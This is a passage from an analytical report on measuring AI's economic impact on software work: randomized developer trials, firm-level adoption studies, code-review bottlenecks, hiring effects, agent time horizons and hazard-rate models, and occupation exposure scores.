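METR avoided the counting problem by choosing the tasks in advance and measuring how long they took. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed bugs and features they planned to work on in large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, but mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working times, including time spent on changes after review.

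Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted time savings, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%.

The trial gives good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of their speed. When METR (2026) surveyed people in May about their AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind.

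The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. Its 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%, and it applies to experts using early-2025 models on code they knew very well. METR's time horizons make the result less surprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, while the average task would have taken a contractor new to these projects far longer than two hours, so the developers were often using AI on work that was too hard for it. They also had limited practice with Cursor, which only 44% had used before.

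### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, collecting data on more than 800 tasks from 47 new developers and ten from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

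METR considers both estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would make them do half their tasks by hand, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another didn't complete any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

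Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 16, saving 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the remaining seven take 14 hours by hand and 13 with AI, so the measured saving is 7% instead of 20%.

Time had also become harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and its *Progress Report* (2026) says newer models speed developers up but gives no figure. Randomizing by developer instead of by task would stop people from holding back selected tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part, and trials like these get harder to run as agents become more useful.

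### Before and after adoption at 718 firms

Company records avoid the problem, because nobody has to give up AI for the study. The largest study of this kind is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* by Chen and Stratton (2026), two economists at Harvard. They used data from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies analyze the work of their engineering teams. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data combine coding activity on GitHub with calendars, staff records, AI use and entries in Jira, a program where teams list work to be done. Chen and Stratton can therefore follow a piece of work from the first lines of code until customers can use it.

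The firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare firms that had adopted it with firms that hadn't yet. Suppose firm A starts using coding agents in March, and its developers go from 100 pull requests a month to 130. Firm B doesn't adopt agents until the following year, but its pull requests rise from 100 to 107 over the same months. Whatever caused firm B's increase of 7 probably affected firm A too, so the estimated effect of agents is the other 23. This method is called difference-in-differences. It is "staggered" because adoption dates vary, so the researchers line up each firm on its own adoption date and then average the results.

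The method assumes that firms A and B would have grown at the same pace without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because adoption dates depend on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots take, which has little to do with a firm's growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they started large new projects. The estimates also average over everyone at a firm, including people who never use the tools. If half the engineers used agents and wrote 60% more code, the estimated gain for the firm would be 30%.

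Chen and Stratton estimate separate effects for assistants (code completion and chat) and for agents. They revised the paper on 14 November, adding data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after a firm adopts AI | Assistants (August version) | Agents (August version) | Agents (November version) |
|---|---|---|---|
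| Lines of code | +12% | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | No significant change | +14%, borderline |

The first two figures for assistants are not statistically significant, but a 9% rise in commits is. Agents have much larger and clearly significant effects on code.

The last row, resolved issues, is the closest to a firm's real output, because an issue counts as resolved only when the finished code goes into use. In the August version, the data ruled out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues. Resolved issues could have become bigger, which would hide a gain, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each one would take an engineer. The average predicted time had not changed.

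The November estimate for resolved issues, 13.7%, is above the upper limit from the August data. Better agents may have begun to raise finished output during the five extra months. The August data include only a few weeks of Claude Opus 4.6, while the November data include several months of it and its successors. However, the sample also shrank to 655 firms, and the result is borderline, so it could be largely chance. Even if the new estimate is right, finished work rose by less than half as much as pull requests did. Neither version covers the models of autumn 2026.

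### Where the extra code gets stuck

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. In the August version of their paper, they found that after firms adopted agents, average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to 25%.

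These figures and the rise in pull requests account for much of the missing output. Before agents, 87 out of every 100 pull requests needed no changes. With agents, the same developers submitted 123 for every 100 they submitted before, and about 92 of those needed no changes, an increase of only about five.

Firms responded by raising the share of workers who reviewed code by 14%. A rough calculation suggests that this barely offset the extra reviews each pull request needed. Suppose a firm's reviewers were already fully busy with 100 reviews a week, and every pull request they sent back needed one more review. They could finish 100 / 1.13 = 88 pull requests a week before agents and 114 / 1.25 = 91 afterwards. The firm's output would rise by about 3%, which fits the small and statistically insignificant effect in the August version.

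The reason reviewers send more code back is less clear. Pull requests did not get larger, so the increase isn't simply due to reviewers having more to read in each one. Agents may write worse first drafts than people do, and reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that "code review was still the bottleneck" at a company where AI-generated code had caused outages. The company now required a senior engineer to approve all such code, and the only person allowed to approve changes on the project could look at the junior engineer's work about once a week. Better models should shorten the delay if poor drafts cause most of it, but a delay caused by company rules will last until managers trust the models enough to change the rules.

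The November version, as Woodruff describes it, suggests why firms can't easily add review capacity by hiring. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, compared with 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. A new employee can start using an agent on the first day but may need months to become a useful reviewer. Most firms have also bought AI review tools, but by March 2026 these appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, according to Pipeline Mag.

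Review seems to protect quality. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, so reviewers apparently caught most of the additional faults, though the data don't include outages. In their simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. These are model results, not forecasts, but they show how much output depends on whether AI can take over review too.

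### A company that handed review to software

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using Cursor or Claude Code, and corrected for the general trend using colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

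The company reached its target after ten months, with pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't raise the count by splitting their work. He and colleagues attribute a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and reached all developers at the same time, so they can't tell whether AI caused it. Difference-in-differences can't identify gains from AI that the comparison group shares, such as those from better review bots that everyone uses.

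The 1.5-fold estimate is uncertain. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12%, and most of the gain came with accumulated use. But people who get a lot done may use AI more, so heavy use could be partly a result of high output. Two stricter methods give average adoption effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

The gains were also larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's trial, in which developers on large, mature projects got no benefit. It also suggests that a young company would gain more from agents than a bank whose main systems are decades old.

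Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The company was therefore spending more than ten times as much on the tool per pull request, although $856 a month was still small compared with an engineer's salary.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, because the company's total tripled while its number of reviewers grew by only half. The company coped by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, 68%, down from 89%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

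This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't undo merged changes more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But both measures mostly catch faults that someone notices quickly, and a security hole or a hard-to-maintain design could go unnoticed for years. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data mostly accepted slower reviews, while this company accepted less human checking, and nobody yet knows which will cost less.

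The right amount of checking may also depend on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests from five coding agents with those of human developers in popular open-source projects. The odds that someone later reversed a change were 0.50 times a common baseline for the best agent and 1.31 times that baseline for the worst. Overall, agents' code needed no more follow-up work per line than human code. However, people may have given agents simpler and better specified tasks, which would make the agents' code look safer than it is.

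### From commits to software people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) study whether new software reaches the public. They combined GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026. The tools include code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until the task is done.

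By 2025 it was hard to find developers who definitely weren't using AI, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. This keeps hidden AI use out of most of the comparison group, but the estimate can include the effects of anything else that changed during the year. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

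The combined effect of all three kinds of tool gets smaller at each stage of production:

| Activity | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A later version covers more than 500,000 developers, according to Pipeline Mag. The effect rose to 3.4 times for commits and 1.8 times for projects, but stayed at 1.3 times for releases.

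Demirer and colleagues found that new apps have become more common since mid-2025 across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, though the increase varies a lot between stores. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have time for more apps, even good ones.

These results are consistent with the large gains on individual tasks. Suppose the login bug at the online shop takes 60 minutes to fix by hand, and people spend another 120 minutes agreeing on the right behaviour, reviewing the fix, testing it with the rest of the shop's software and releasing it. An agent that cuts the 60 minutes to 15 makes the coding four times as fast, but the whole job only 1.3 times as fast, because the total falls from 180 minutes to 135. If the review then takes 20 minutes longer because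 nobody on the team wrote the code, the total rises to 155 minutes, which is 1.16 times as fast as doing the job by hand.

A firm's output also depends on how developers use the 45 minutes they save. If they build things that weren't worth building without AI, the number of pull requests rises but the firm has little more to sell.

The studies also cover different software. Demirer and colleagues mainly observe public projects and leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use, while Chen and Stratton observe companies that pay for software that analyzes their engineers' work. Since both find smaller gains in finished software than in earlier stages of the work, the pattern is unlikely to come from one unusual sample or method. How much the gains shrink is much less certain, especially for the newest agents.

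### Effects on hiring

If agents raise productivity without raising output much, we might expect firms to need fewer engineers. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff. For engineers, they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so firms could have cut one engineer in ten without the study detecting it.

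Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found a clearer effect on hiring. They studied 5,425 large firms up to June 2025, so their results cover GitHub's assistant, Copilot, not today's agents. Firms that adopted Copilot had already been growing faster, so a simple comparison, which suggests they employed 1.8% more software engineers after adopting it, is misleading.

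To get around this, Raymond and Dillon used the dates when firms were due to review their existing GitHub contracts. The firms had fixed these dates before Copilot came out, and GitHub had a chance to sell it at each review. A year after a review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot, and their hiring of technical workers had fallen by 0.087 on a logarithmic scale, or about 8%. If the whole fall came from firms that bought Copilot because of the review, the effect on those firms was −0.087 / 0.193 = −0.45, a 36% drop in hiring. The interval is very wide, from 3% to 65%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45%, while Raymond and Dillon detected no change in the number of people leaving.

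A drop in hiring of this size could easily go undetected in Chen and Stratton's measure, because hiring changes the size of a workforce slowly. If a firm normally hires new engineers equal to 15% of its engineering staff each year, cutting that hiring by 36% leaves it after a year with about 5% fewer engineers than it would otherwise have had.

Payroll records show a similar pattern across the wider economy. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data on millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The study compares occupations rather than firms with and without AI, so anything else that hurt entry-level hiring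 in the exposed occupations could explain part of the gap. Together with Raymond and Dillon's results, it suggests that early effects of AI on jobs are likely to appear in the hiring of beginners before they appear in total employment.

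## From success rates to a share of work

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Estimating how much time this saves also requires knowing how long it takes to check the agents' work, and estimating how much of a job AI could do requires knowing how long the job's tasks take. The 46% success rate therefore doesn't mean that agents can take over 46% of such work, or that researchers now get through it almost twice as fast.

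### When delegating saves time

If the check catches every failure, the earlier formula for the cost of delegating gives

time saved = p × h − c

Here h is the time the task takes by hand, p the agent's chance of success and c the time spent writing the request and checking the result. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate and 45 minutes of writing and checking, the saving is 0.46 × 3 − 0.75 = 0.63 hours, or 38 minutes. The agent succeeds at almost half of these tasks, but the researcher gets through them only 1.27 times as fast. At the 23% success rate of March 2026, she would have lost about four minutes per task. Agents can therefore improve without changing how people work until their success rate passes the break-even point.

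The agent also costs money, even when its run fails. If an hour of the researcher's time costs $100, the 0.63 hours are worth $63, and the company gains only if the agent's run costs less than that.

Checks also miss errors. Suppose the researcher's check catches nine errors in ten. The agent fails on 54% of tasks, so she accepts a faulty result on 5.4% of tasks. At first she saves slightly more time, an average of 0.79 hours per task instead of 0.63, because she doesn't redo work she thinks is correct. But if a missed error causes more than about 15 hours of extra work later, delegating loses time overall. At a success rate of 90%, with the same check, she would accept a faulty result on only 1% of tasks, and a missed error would have to cause almost 200 hours of extra work before delegating lost time. The higher success rate makes the immediate saving 2.5 times as large, and it lets her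 delegate tasks on which a missed error would cause 13 times as much extra work.

How much a better agent helps also depends on how someone uses it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers. One has to check the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often. Her success rate can't go above 100%, so on the three-hour task she can never save more than 2.25 hours unless checking gets quicker. The other wants the agent to do the longest task it can at a tolerable error rate, and there is no upper limit on that length. Better models help the first engineer less and less but keep helping the second, as long as she can check a week of work without spending days on it.

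### A constant chance of failure

Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and the 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has a 25% chance of getting through both. For a task of t hours and a 50% horizon of H hours, the chance of success is

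p(t) = (1/2)^(t/H)

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

t = H × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 × H

The same calculation puts the 90% horizon at about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth. After the 50% horizon reaches a given task length, a user who needs an 80% success rate at that length would have to wait another 1.6 doublings, and one who needs 99% would have to wait 6.1. At METR's estimate of 131 days per doubling, those waits are seven months and a little over two years.

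We would expect a constant failure rate if a task were a long chain of equally risky steps and one mistake ruined the whole attempt. An agent that goes wrong on 1% of its steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, since 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5. With an error rate of 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and with 0.1%, 693. A small gain in accuracy per step, from 99% to 99.5%, therefore doubles the horizon.

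Agents can also recover from mistakes. The agent that fixed the login bug first broke logins for some customers, saw a test fail and repaired the damage. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps but repairs four fifths of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.2%, which extends its horizon from 69 steps to about 350. Recovering from mistakes may matter more than avoiding them. Fogelson and colleagues apply the chain formula to the individual tokens a model writes, and calculate that halving the error rate, which roughly doubles the horizon, would take about 90 times as much compute if done through larger training runs alone. Horizons have doubled every few months, but nobody has increased their compute 90-fold that often. Better training methods and better recovery from errors probably account for much of the difference, although the token formula may be too crude for agents.

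### Measured horizons don't fit the simple model

If the failure rate were constant, every model's 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The measured ratios are lower. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of about 0.17 to 0.25. The table gives four examples. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for GPT-5 come from a forum post, *tdko's Shortform*.

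| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

Under Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes and would succeed on 10% of 40-hour tasks, while METR's curve gives 33% for tasks of that length. So real agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than Ord's model implies.

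Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the human times, which make success seem to fall more gradually than it does. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting these errors might cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. That would raise the ratio for Opus 4.6 from 0.10 to 0.17, still well below 0.32. Both corrections are very uncertain.

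Hamilton (2026) suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. His formula for the chance of success comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last:

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is less than 1. Hamilton estimated a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best AI models of the time and 0.37 for METR's human testers. These estimates suggest that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while agents keep making mistakes throughout. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

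Ord found this convincing and withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. He also warned in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that nobody knows the horizons at very high success rates. Hamilton's formula fits the data about as well as METR's, but its 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long. A company that needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 can't rely on either figure and would have to test the agent on the company's own short tasks.

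### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

In a 2025 footnote, Ord mentioned another explanation for the low ratios. Suppose an agent's failure rate never changes during a task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's average success rate falls to 80% for tasks of 38 minutes and to 50% for tasks of 2 hours 36 minutes. The ratio is 0.245, almost exactly that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent fails many hard tasks early on, so most of its successes on long tasks are on easy ones. This makes the agent appear to become more reliable as it works, even though its failure rate within each task is constant.

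In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that this is a general problem. Whenever METR's curve has a ratio of a quarter or less, the same curve can be produced by a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or by a mixture in which every task's failure rate rises. Nine of the ten leading models that Zhao examined in METR's January 2026 data have such a ratio. Success curves therefore can't show that agents get more reliable during a task, however many tasks METR adds.

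Zhao used repeated attempts at the same task to account for how much tasks differ from one another. He found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task, and some signs that they rise for the strongest models. But the analysis assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

Zhao tested that assumption on a long chain of simple sums, where software can check every step. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The experiments show that the same step can be harder inside a longer task, though they tested small models on arithmetic, not agents changing real software.

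A manager would respond differently to each explanation. If some tasks are much harder than others, it helps to learn which ones the agent can do. If errors build up during a task, it helps to split the task and check partway. For example, an agent might have a constant failure rate and a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task. If it does the task in one piece, a person has to redo four hours of work on average. If the task is split in half, with a check after each half, the agent has a 71% chance on each, and the person redoes an average of 2.3 hours. The extra check is worthwhile if it takes less than about 1 hour 40 minutes. Splitting can help even more if the length of a task itself raises the error rate at each step. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, its error rate fell back to about what it is on a short task.

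Differences between tasks also make "80% success" ambiguous. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains that it can mean an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, which is roughly what METR calculates, or an 80% chance on a random task of that length. The second is usually harder to reach, because a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which the two meanings give 80% horizons that differ about tenfold. The second meaning is the relevant one for estimating a share of work, because the job includes the hard tasks.

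### From task lengths to a share of hours

Suppose a developer does nine one-hour tasks and one nine-hour task. An agent that can do only the one-hour tasks covers 90% of her tasks but half of her hours. A longer time horizon is therefore worth more to people who spend more of their hours on long tasks, and estimating the difference requires data on task lengths.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) makes such an estimate for AI research. He assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, so the automatable share is the share of working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon. He calculates the distribution of hours for 96 of METR's tasks with measured human times, and for 246 real issues from METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers. The first two rows of the table follow from his figures. In the last row,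 the figure for METR's tasks is an extrapolation, and the figure for the developers' issues follows from the length of the longest issue, which took ten hours.

| Longest task AI can do | Share of hours, METR's timed tasks | Share of hours, developers' issues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 26% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 63% | 90% |
| 16 hours | about 85% | 100% |

Only 15 of METR's 96 tasks take more than four hours, but they account for 74% of the total time. Doubling the horizon from four hours to eight adds 37 percentage points to the share of work automated on METR's tasks and 22 on the developers' issues. The next doubling adds about 22 and 10 points. The same progress in AI can thus automate very different amounts of work, depending on how the hours are divided between short and long tasks.

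For long tasks, Tadepalli uses a Pareto distribution, a standard formula for quantities with a few very large values. Each doubling of the horizon then removes the same proportion of the remaining work, which he estimates at about 60%, with a range of 30% to 73%. At 60%, if 37% of the hours are left at an eight-hour horizon, 15% are left at 16 hours and 6% at 32. None of the tasks METR measured is longer than 18.5 hours, so nobody has checked the formula on longer tasks, where it matters most.

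Neither set of tasks is representative of anyone's job. METR chose its tasks to test AI, and it asked the developers for issues that would take at most two hours, or for longer ones split into parts. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals reported a median of four hours per task and a maximum of 605. Task length also depends on how people divide work into tasks. One team might record a two-week project as one task and another as twenty.

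Assuming that AI can do everything below its horizon and nothing above it causes an even bigger problem. At the 50% horizon, an agent fails half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of twelve hours, which is longer than any of the developers' issues took, so by this rule it could do all of them. If the limit is instead its 80% horizon of 70 minutes, the share of the work it could do drops to less than half, because the median issue took about 72 minutes and the longer issues contain most of the hours.

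The developers also knew their code. If METR's contractors would need 5 to 18 times as long for the same work, a twelve-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a developer's time. About three quarters of the issues took longer than 40 minutes. The automatable share for one model and one set of tasks can therefore range from a small fraction to 100%. Anyone reporting such a figure needs to state the success rate it requires and whose hours it counts.

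Even if horizons followed a steady trend, the share of work would not grow steadily. Horizons can also double more easily at some task lengths than at others, as Nguyen and Fithian found for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

### The work that remains

If agents reduce a share s of the hours to zero and the rest takes as long as before, the work takes 1 − s of its original time. The speed-up is then

1 / (1 − s)

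Removing half the hours doubles the speed, and removing 80% makes the work five times as fast. After that, agents can't speed up the work by getting better at the same 80%, because the other 20% still takes as long as before, a limit programmers know as Amdahl's law.

People still spend time on automated tasks, because someone has to write the requests and check the results. Suppose this takes a quarter of the time the work would take by hand, and the agents always succeed. Automating 80% of the hours then leaves 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original time, so the speed-up is 2.5 times instead of five. Even if agents did every task, the speed-up would be only four times. As agents take on more of the work, faster checking becomes more valuable than a further increase in the share they can do.

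The formula also assumes that each task has to grow in step with the others. A car needs four wheels, and making 40 wheels doesn't help if the firm can't make more engines. Some tasks are more flexible. A research team could run many cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when tasks must stay in fixed proportions. In the model of Tadepalli, the highest possible speed-up is

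1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

This equals the simpler formula when σ is zero and rises quickly as σ grows. The table compares the results. The last column uses Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61.

| Share of hours automated | Fixed proportions, no checking | Fixed proportions, checking takes a quarter | Flexible proportions (σ = 0.61), no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 | 62 |
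| 90% | 10 | 3.1 | about 370 |

The difference between 5 and 62 depends entirely on one number. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from a model of economic growth, and acknowledges that no direct estimate exists for AI research. Related estimates, for computing power and human labour in research, range from no flexibility to a great deal.

The large figures also require unlimited AI labour. In the same model, output cannot exceed what all the people and agents together could produce. If ten researchers have agents that can do the work of 20 more people, output can at most triple, even if the agents can do 90% of the tasks. Tadepalli concludes that an acceleration of AI research is more likely to be limited by the cost of running AI than by the range of tasks it can do.

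### Why firms may stop at partial automation

Even if an agent could do a whole task, automating all of it might not be worthwhile. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass describes work by Neil Thompson, Martin Fleming and colleagues at MIT, who argue that firms choose how much of a task to automate. The routine part is often cheap to automate, but automating the remaining rare cases can cost more than it saves. Tasks with few, simple parts are therefore the best candidates for full automation.

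Scale matters as well. Suppose handling refund requests costs a firm $50 an hour. A system that takes over 70% of the hours costs $10,000 a year, one that takes over 90% costs $25,000, and one that handles everything costs $80,000. These invented figures give the following net savings per year:

| Hours spent on refunds each year | Automate 70% | Automate 90% | Automate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | −$30,000 |
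| 10,000 | $340,000 | $425,000 | $420,000 |
| 100,000 | $3,490,000 | $4,475,000 | $4,920,000 |

The small firm should stop automating at 70% and the medium one at 90%, while the largest should automate everything. A supplier that sells the same system to a hundred small firms could also reach the scale at which automating the last 10% is profitable.

The MIT researchers found that less than 4% of US pay goes to work that firms would find worthwhile to automate with computer vision. The share is probably higher for AI agents. A vision system often has to be built for one purpose, such as spotting faults in a particular product, whereas millions of customers already share the cost of developing Codex or Claude Code. For an agent, the expensive last part is more likely to be handling unusual cases and checking the work than building the system.

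Partial automation also changes the job that is left. Krass summarizes a paper by David Autor and Thompson that compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs, leaving accounting clerks with decisions that require training and inventory clerks with counting and weighing. Autor and Thompson predicted that wages would rise and the number of jobs would fall for accounting clerks, and that the opposite would happen for inventory clerks. The data supported both predictions. If half of an occupation's work can be automated, the occupation could become smaller and better paid or larger and worse paid, depending on which half.

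### Reorganising work around agents

The gains could be larger because firms can also change the remaining work. At the online shop, coding takes 60 of the 180 minutes between a complaint about logins and a released fix, so even an agent that coded instantly could make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast if nothing else changed. But people might spend 120 minutes on the other steps because each release used to be expensive and slow to undo. The shop could have software test each fix, release it to a few customers first and withdraw it automatically if logins fail. If that cut the other steps to 40 minutes, the process would be 4.5 times as fast with the instant agent and 1.8 times as fast without it.

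Firms could also use agents for work that nobody would have paid a person to do. A developer could ask for three complete versions of a feature and keep the best, instead of spending a day deciding which to build. In practice, a high σ means changes like this, so a study of existing tasks can underestimate the eventual gain.

There is still little evidence for such gains. The company that doubled its pull requests per developer reorganised and had people review a smaller share of the code. But across the 718 firms Chen and Stratton studied, slower reviews offset much of the increase in code. Those firms had used agents for only a short time, and changing how a company works takes longer than buying software, so the results are weak evidence of what the firms will achieve in five years.

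How far a firm can reorganise depends on why people still do the remaining steps. It can drop a meeting or a manual test that agents have made unnecessary, but not a radiologist's legally required signature, and it would be unwise to drop the only check that catches expensive errors. At a 46% success rate, a researcher who skipped the check would end up with a faulty result more than half the time.

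## Occupation ratings and worker surveys

Researchers have tested agents on only a tiny part of the 18,838 tasks in O\*NET. To estimate how much of a country's work AI could do, they have people or language models judge tasks without testing agents on them. Worker surveys and usage records give some idea of how much of that work people actually hand to AI. The best-known figures for computing jobs range from 10% to 94%, largely because they count different things.

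### From a list of tasks to a percentage

An exposure study takes a list of tasks, rates each one for whether AI could help with it, and averages the ratings, often giving more weight to tasks that matter more or take longer. The standard ratings for language models come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They sorted O\*NET's tasks into three groups:

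- **No exposure (E0):** a language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality.
- **Direct exposure (E1):** a chatbot alone could at least halve the time a person needs, at the same quality.
- **Exposure with added software (E2):** a chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of the model could.

If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of tasks in those two groups, an occupation gets three scores:

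α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

If a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four need added software, its exposure is 20% when only the direct tasks count (α), 40% when the four software-dependent tasks count half, and 60% when they count fully (ζ). Across all US tasks, human raters put α at 15% and ζ at 47%, while GPT-4, which rated the tasks separately, put them at 14% and 56%. The reported share of "exposed" work can therefore vary up to about fourfold with the choice of score, even when there is no disagreement about what AI can do.

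Exposure estimates also depend on how tasks and jobs are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues count a job's core tasks twice as heavily as its supplementary ones. Other studies weight tasks by hours, and totals for a whole economy can weight jobs by number of workers or by total wages. Suppose a town has ten cooks who earn $30,000 each and five analysts who earn $90,000 each, and that 10% of the cooks' work and 80% of the analysts' work is exposed. The town's exposure is 33% when jobs are weighted by number of workers and 52% when they are weighted by total wages.

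Even at 100% exposure, a person might still be doing the whole job, only twice as fast.

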